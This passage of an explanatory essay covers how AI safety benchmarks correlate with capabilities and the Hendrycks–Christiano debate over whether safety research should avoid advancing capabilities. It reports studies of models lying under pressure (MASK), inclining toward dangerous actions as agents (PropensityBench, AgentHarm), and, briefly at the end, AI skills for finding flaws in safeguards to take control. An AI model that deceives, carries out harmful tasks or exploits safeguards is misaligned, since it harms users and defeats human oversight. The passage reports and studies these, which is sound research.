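One of the paper's authors agreed that the correlations do not show causation and depend on the choice of models and capabilities benchmarks. The author called the correlations a practical starting point for finding problems that will persist with scale, and suggested comparing models trained in the same way, or even models from one family. The paper recommends rechecking the correlations as training methods change.

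Its results show that training can greatly change how a safety benchmark correlates with capabilities. Resistance to jailbreaks written by people had a correlation of −79.2% among base models and −31.4% among chat models. For CrowS-Pairs, a test of stereotypes, the correlation was −31.6% among base models and 28.5% among chat models.

Researchers can also deal with confounding by comparing a fixed model's results with and without a safety method, as is already common in anomaly detection. Ren and colleagues doubt that researchers will keep the model fixed once a benchmark becomes popular, because it is often easier to raise the score with a better model. They prefer metrics with the control built in, such as RMS calibration error. Such metrics help with comparisons between models, but researchers still need to test a fixed model with and without a particular method to find out how it affects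 capabilities.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

The models in the 2024 study are now old, and its main analysis included only models with openly available weights. Later studies have used newer models and filled some of the gaps.

The MASK benchmark, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released in 2025, measures a model's honesty separately from its accuracy. Researchers ask a model neutral questions to find out what it believes, then pressure it to say something else and check whether it contradicts itself. Larger models were more accurate but not more honest. This supports Hendrycks and Woodside's decision to split truthfulness into parts, although Hendrycks also worked on MASK.

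*PropensityBench* (2025) tested how inclined models are to use dangerous capabilities when they work as agents. As with MACHIAVELLI, a model's capabilities were a poor guide to how it tended to behave. The correlation between a model's general quality and its safety was only about 0.10, and Claude 4 Sonnet was safer than most of the models ranked above it for quality.

In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (July 2026) warned that small samples of models can give misleading correlations. They ran four safety benchmarks for AI agents on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. In one, R-Judge, a model reads records of what agents did and judges whether they were unsafe. In another, AgentHarm, the model acts as the agent and is given harmful tasks. Among the first seven models, those that were better at recognising harmless records tended to carry out more of the harmful tasks,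 and the correlation between the two safety scores was −0.64. With 18 models, it was +0.02. When Wang and colleagues drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least +0.5 or at most −0.5.

The correlation with capabilities also depended on which models and which metric were used. The share of harmless R-Judge records that a model recognised as harmless had a correlation of 0.85 with its MMLU score across nine models, but 0.16 across twenty. For F1, R-Judge's official score, the correlation with MMLU was 0.76. F1 is also easy to game, since a program that called every record unsafe would score 0.69, higher than five of the 21 models with valid results.

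The same problem affects the 2024 figures. If two properties are unrelated, their rank correlation across n independent models has a standard deviation of 1/√(n − 1), which is 0.41 for seven models and 0.20 for 26. With 26 models, chance would produce a correlation stronger than about ±39% one time in twenty. Eight of the 26 chat models also belonged to the Qwen 1.5 family, so the models were not independent. Figures around 80% are too large for chance to explain, but many of the low and moderately negative ones could easily change with a different selection of models.

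Iranmanesh, Lotfi and colleagues (2026) tested much newer models in October 2026 for *HearsayBench*. They wrote 400 requests for advice as if from people whose options are narrower than they say, such as a stateless person for whom going to the police could mean detention. A language model scored the advice of 15 models on understanding, feasibility, tone and honesty, and separately on whether it was safe to follow.

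Iranmanesh and colleagues conclude that stronger models do not give consistently safer advice. Within the Claude family, Opus 4.8 scored higher overall than Sonnet 4.6 (3.99 against 3.44 on a five-point scale) but slightly lower on safety (2.86 against 2.95). GPT-6.1 Sol scored higher than GPT-5.5 both overall (4.39 against 3.26) and on safety (3.08 against 2.59).

In their published scores, the correlation between overall quality and safety also depends heavily on which models are included. The rank correlation is about 0.87 across all 15 models, mainly because the weakest do badly on both, but only about 0.15 among the eight best. Eight models is a very small sample, and the overall score measures the quality of advice rather than general capabilities. Still, a developer choosing among the best models could not assume that the one with the highest overall score would give the safest advice.

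## Whether safety researchers should avoid all capabilities externalities

### The case for a strict rule

Hendrycks and Woodside recommend that safety researchers avoid capabilities externalities altogether, rather than weigh each project's benefit to safety against its effect on capabilities, partly because these researchers have better uses for their time. Many people already work on general capabilities, so one more adds little, whereas Hendrycks and Mazeika see plenty of neglected safety problems that researchers can study without stronger models.

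Some companies argue that they must advance capabilities to build powerful AI before less careful rivals do. Hendrycks and Mazeika doubt that any company could reliably keep a large lead over the whole field. Even if one could, they say, it might reduce risk more by putting the extra resources into safety research.

Hendrycks added an argument about human judgement in an online exchange with Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020. They were commenting on *Transcript of Sam Altman’s interview touching on AI safety*, from January 2023, in which Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, calls capabilities and alignment research "almost the same thing", because progress on each has helped the other. Neither accepted this as a reason to advance capabilities. Christiano said that what matters is how safe AI systems are when they become able to do serious harm, and that reaching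 that point sooner doesn't make them safer.

Hendrycks agreed with Christiano that the goal is a better balance between safety and capabilities, but he didn't want researchers to choose projects by asking which would improve the balance most. He borrowed a distinction from ethics between a criterion of rightness, which defines what makes an action right, and a decision procedure, which is how people decide what to do. A doctor may believe that the right action is whatever helps patients most, and still refuse all gifts from drug companies because gifts could bias her judgement. Similarly, Hendrycks thought researchers are more likely to improve the balance if they aim for minimal capabilities externalities.

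Hendrycks's reasons were uncertainty, the large rewards for building superhuman models, competition and motivated reasoning. A researcher whose employer would profit from a project may easily overestimate how much it will help safety. He also thought a large field needs a goal with measurable effects, and he did not want thousands of researchers pursuing whichever capabilities they expected to reduce risk later. He admitted he might be unusually risk-averse and that researchers would not always meet the standard.

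Hendrycks and Woodside make a narrow exception for a time when safety research cannot advance without stronger general capabilities. They reject spending years on general capabilities just to begin studying a particular safety problem.

Most published safety research doesn't seem to have reached that point. In 2026, a LessWrong user collected 521 papers and posts from 2019 to 2025 and had a language model rate how far each one depended on frontier models, the most capable of their time. Of the 477 it could rate, only 13 (2.7%) needed a frontier model for their main result. Another 307 (64%) got their main result with weaker models or none. In the other 157, stronger models helped but were not essential. Among the most cited quarter, 7.3% needed a frontier model.

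These figures leave out projects that researchers never attempted because the available models were too weak. They also don't show that safety research would have gone as well if capabilities had stopped improving in 2019, since many of the "weaker" models relied on advances made after 2019.

### Christiano's objections

Christiano accepted a narrower rule, that safety researchers should not rush to build bigger models in order to study safety problems sooner. That work deliberately raises capabilities, so it affects them more, and researchers can do most of the useful safety work later, when stronger models are available anyway. But he thought avoiding every externality would mean giving up realistic approaches to safety in return for small delays.

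Much of the exchange was about what counts as a capability. Christiano argued that any robustness research that works in practice will make AI products more valuable, because unreliability keeps AI out of many applications. Hendrycks replied that commercial value is not the same as general capability, and pointed again to adversarial robustness, which tends to lower accuracy on ordinary images. He said that if work on adversarial robustness ever became the best way to raise accuracy, many capabilities researchers would take it up and safety researchers should work on something else.

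Hendrycks and Woodside had already granted that safer products may spread faster and so bring dangerous AI closer. They thought this effect was very small compared with that of direct capabilities work. They also pointed out that people who object to anything that might speed up AI would have to stop warning about its dangers, because warnings can attract investment too.

Christiano disagreed even more strongly about honesty. Companies such as Google were reluctant to release systems that confidently said false things, so he expected a solution to be worth a great deal to them. Hendrycks replied with the essay's distinction between honesty and accuracy. He cited a paper by Collin Burns and colleagues, who looked inside a language model for signs of which statements it represents as true, as an example of honesty research without externalities. The distinction answers part of the objection,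 because a company that wants correct answers needs accuracy as well as honesty, but a model that admits when it doesn't know is also easier to sell.

Hendrycks pointed out that he could not name a leading model whose accuracy had improved because of interpretability (also called transparency) research. Christiano thought the capabilities externalities were often far from zero, especially for work that gives real insight into what models are doing. Nate Soares of MIRI supports interpretability research and suspects that it is not yet close to insights that would greatly improve capabilities. But he expects that if researchers come to understand models well enough to make a real difference to safety, they will find ways to improve capabilities first.

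Hendrycks's main example of harm was InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that an alignment team at OpenAI trained with human feedback to follow instructions. He said this work led to ChatGPT much sooner, which made Google compete harder and drew many billions of dollars into AI. This is hard to reconcile with his reply about robustness, because here the harm came largely through commercial value. InstructGPT fits his definition, since his list of general capabilities includes executing clear instructions. But a safety method that improves nothing on the list could still make a product successful enough to attract investment.

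Christiano put more of the blame on OpenAI's decision to release ChatGPT free to everyone. Anthropic had trained a very similar assistant much earlier and used it for research with almost no publicity. He thought people should object to companies generating hype for their own advantage, rather than to safety research that makes products more viable.

### Whether RLHF was worth the cost

Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, defended his part in developing reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). When he began, most machine learning researchers he spoke to thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgements, so they had little interest in the harder problems that would come later, such as the problem that people may be unable to tell whether a model's answer is good. More ambitious proposals, such as having AI systems debate each other in front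 of a human judge, also need a way to learn from expensive judgements. Christiano thought researchers had to build RLHF before they could test these proposals.

He also thought RLHF had done little to speed up AI, because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well and others would have developed RLHF before long. In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, he added that John Schulman, whose team built ChatGPT, would obviously have done RLHF "or something else equally good".

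Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, disagreed. He guessed that ChatGPT had done as much for capabilities as about $10 billion of extra investment, and attributed most of that effect to RLHF. He noted that between the releases of GPT-3 and ChatGPT, Anthropic was the only other capabilities lab to set up its own RLHF system, and it had many of the same people. Christiano replied that ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was a conversational assistant that anyone could easily try. He thought people had underestimated language models and would have realized this by the time GPT-4 appeared. He also thought that if every important event in AI were credited with an effect this large, the total would far exceed the amount by which AI investment could have varied.

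Altman's interview is some evidence for Christiano's view. The model behind ChatGPT had been available to software developers for about ten months, and Altman was surprised that nobody had built a popular chatbot with it. But OpenAI had already trained its earlier models to follow instructions, so the delay doesn't show how much that training contributed.

Habryka also said that defenders of RLHF research had told him both that it would not speed up AI much and that it was valuable because nobody else was likely to do it, which he found hard to reconcile. If other people would have developed RLHF a year later, developing it early brought forward a year of harm as well as a year of benefit. A defender therefore can't dismiss only the harm on the grounds that others would probably have developed RLHF anyway. Christiano said he had always expected someone to develop it sooner or later. His stronger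 defence is that the benefits can build up, because an early start gives safety researchers more time to find RLHF's faults and work on better methods.

*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* criticises the idea that advancing capabilities matters little if others would soon do the same. It argues that the downsides are much larger than they appear, and that a plausible argument is not enough to justify the risk.

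### How much acceleration a safety gain is worth

Christiano proposed to judge research by

value = safety progress − X × acceleration

where X is the amount of safety progress that would just make up for one unit of acceleration. He compared a project that produces one unit of safety progress and no capabilities with another that produces ten units of safety progress and one of capabilities. A unit means an advance that takes a similar amount of work to find. If one unit of capabilities causes one unit of acceleration, the first project is worth 1 and the second is worth 10 − X, so the first is better only if X is greater than 9.

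Someone who ranked projects by their ratio of safety to capabilities would always choose the first, because dividing by zero makes its ratio infinite. They would choose it even if the second produced a million units of safety progress. A ratio for the whole field gives a different answer. If the field has already made S units of safety progress and C units of capabilities progress, the second project gives the better overall ratio whenever

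9C > S + 1

With S = 20 and C = 100, the first project raises the ratio from 0.20 to 0.21, while the second raises it to about 0.30. A project that Hendrycks's rule excludes can therefore do more to improve the overall balance, which is the goal he accepts.

The rule may still do better if researchers misjudge their own projects. Suppose X is 5. The second project is then worth 5 if the estimates are right, but −7 if it actually produces three units of safety progress and two of acceleration. A researcher should then prefer it to the safer project only if the estimates have more than a two-in-three chance of being right. Christiano objected that Hendrycks was following a fixed rule where most of the good reasons for fixed rules do not apply. He also said he had seen no reasonable rough calculation that supported so much emphasis on externalities.

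Christiano roughly estimated that if 10% of AI researchers worked on safety and ignored externalities completely, they would speed up AI progress by less than 1%. Even if the same number of extra people worked directly on capabilities, he expected a gain of only about 3%, because researchers get in each other's way and progress depends heavily on computing power. Safety researchers would add less because they are not trying to speed things up. A 1% speedup would shorten ten years of progress by about five weeks. He guessed that his own work at OpenAI had brought powerful AI closer by perhaps a few days.

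An average can hide a few very influential projects, and Hendrycks and Woodside expect a small share of research to have most of the impact. Another commenter suggested safety researchers have unusually valuable ideas, citing Christiano's early work on human feedback. Christiano replied that clever ideas had mattered less than spending money on larger models. He thought people concerned about safety had sped up AI mainly by helping OpenAI train GPT-3. They did this deliberately, so it was not a side effect of safety research.

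Soares thinks this accounting leaves out the fact that some alignment work must be done in sequence. Extra researchers can speed up work that many people can do at once, but they help much less when each step depends on the one before. He believes the sequential work is the bottleneck, so losing time does serious harm even in exchange for a lot of other safety progress. This corresponds to a large X in Christiano's formula.

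Christiano has two reasons for thinking X is small. He expects most effective safety work to happen when researchers can study systems that are close to being dangerous, so he places less value on extra time now. He also thinks slowing AI today could make it advance faster later. If people underestimate AI for longer and spend less on it, they may suddenly increase their spending when they realise what it can do.

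Alignment researchers generally seem to reject a strict ban. *The case for a negative alignment tax* describes a survey of more than a hundred grant-funded researchers, about 70% of whom disagreed with the statement that nobody should do alignment research that has some probability of advancing capabilities. But almost any experiment has *some* probability of doing so. Hendrycks asks only that externalities be as small as possible, so a researcher could disagree with the survey's statement and still accept his rule.

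### Who will use the research

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher who has long worked on existential risk, objects to treating any technical advance as safe in itself. He says advances in safety and alignment almost always shorten the time until powerful AI. If researchers find a better way to make AI do what people want, companies use it almost immediately to release products sooner and to build better tools for their own developers. Someone building a dangerous AI can also use an obedient AI to help write the code and a truthful one to answer questions.

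The essay's two-step test measures what a method does to a model's scores, but not how people will use the method. Two companies could apply the same method with the same effect on those scores, and one might use it to prevent accidents while the other used it to release a more dangerous system. Critch wants researchers to work out who will receive their ideas and what those people are likely to do with them. He doesn't conclude that researchers should always try to slow AI down, because he thinks faster progress can sometimes make people safer.

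Avoiding all capabilities externalities is hard for published research, which anyone can use. Soares has suggested that interpretability researchers keep results private if those results could significantly advance capabilities, and share them only within a network of people who promise not to use them that way. He admits that secrecy would slow the research, and he wants people to worry first about the capabilities work that others publish.

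Woodside later proposed to stop arguing about whether a project is "really" alignment or capabilities. Posting as TW123, he suggested two other questions:

- Could the research reduce existential risk, after taking into account any harm from speeding up AI?
- Do the market, governments, public opinion and social status give people too little reason to do it?

By this standard, a method can be a good choice at one time and a poor one later. RLHF was arguably neglected in 2017, when most researchers thought it impractical. After ChatGPT, companies had strong commercial reasons to improve it, so somebody trying to reduce risk might do more good by working on something else. But researchers still have to estimate the effect on existential risk, which is the kind of judgement Hendrycks wanted them to rely on less.

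### Building better AI alignment researchers

By 2026, some safety researchers wanted to improve certain capabilities on purpose, so that AI could take over more alignment research. Ryan Greenblatt and Julian Stastny argued that to do this well, an AI would need to be good at both AI research and messy conceptual problems. They thought it safer to hand the work to less capable systems, so they suggested advancing these skills ahead of general capabilities. Wei Dai proposed making AI better at strategy so that it might help people arrange a pause in AI development, but warned that this could also make things worse.

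A critic on LessWrong called such projects a bad bet. AI is poor at questions with no clear right answer, which holds back both alignment and capabilities research, so fixing this could speed up both. The critic gave the example of asking a model to think step by step, which began as a simple way to get better answers from existing models but also helped inspire new training methods and led to a new generation of reasoning models.

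Faster progress would also leave less time for work that AI can't easily speed up, such as persuading politicians to support a pause. And people would need to trust an AI before letting it do important alignment research. The critic expected that trust to be harder to achieve than the ability to do the research, and preferred to work on alignment directly.

A researcher who was developing training data to improve AI's reasoning about philosophy replied that companies already work so hard on general capabilities that outsiders can add little, but that outsiders can make more difference to skills companies neglect. As a comparison, the researcher imagined one of the last speakers of Ainu, a language of northern Japan, teaching it to language models. The models could become much better at discussing ethics in Ainu without becoming much better at discussing ethics in general.

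Hendrycks and Mazeika argued that safety researchers should not work on general capabilities because many people already do. This shows that safety researchers would gain little by working on capabilities directly, but it also suggests that small side effects on capabilities from their other work would do little harm.

The two sides also disagreed about how far philosophical skill would carry over to AI research. Companies can train models on mathematics and programming by rewarding answers that a computer can check. Philosophical answers can rarely be checked this way, so the researcher thought that better training methods for philosophy would help less with mathematics or AI research. The critic replied that AI researchers also make judgements without a known answer, such as which new design to try. Researchers could test this by training a model on philosophical discussions and measuring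 whether it also became better at AI research. Even if it did not, somebody else might still adapt the training method for other purposes.

The researcher was more worried about skills that could help an AI take control and that companies have little reason to teach, such as finding flaws in the safeguards around AI systems. Because few others are working on these skills, a small outside project could have a large effect on them.
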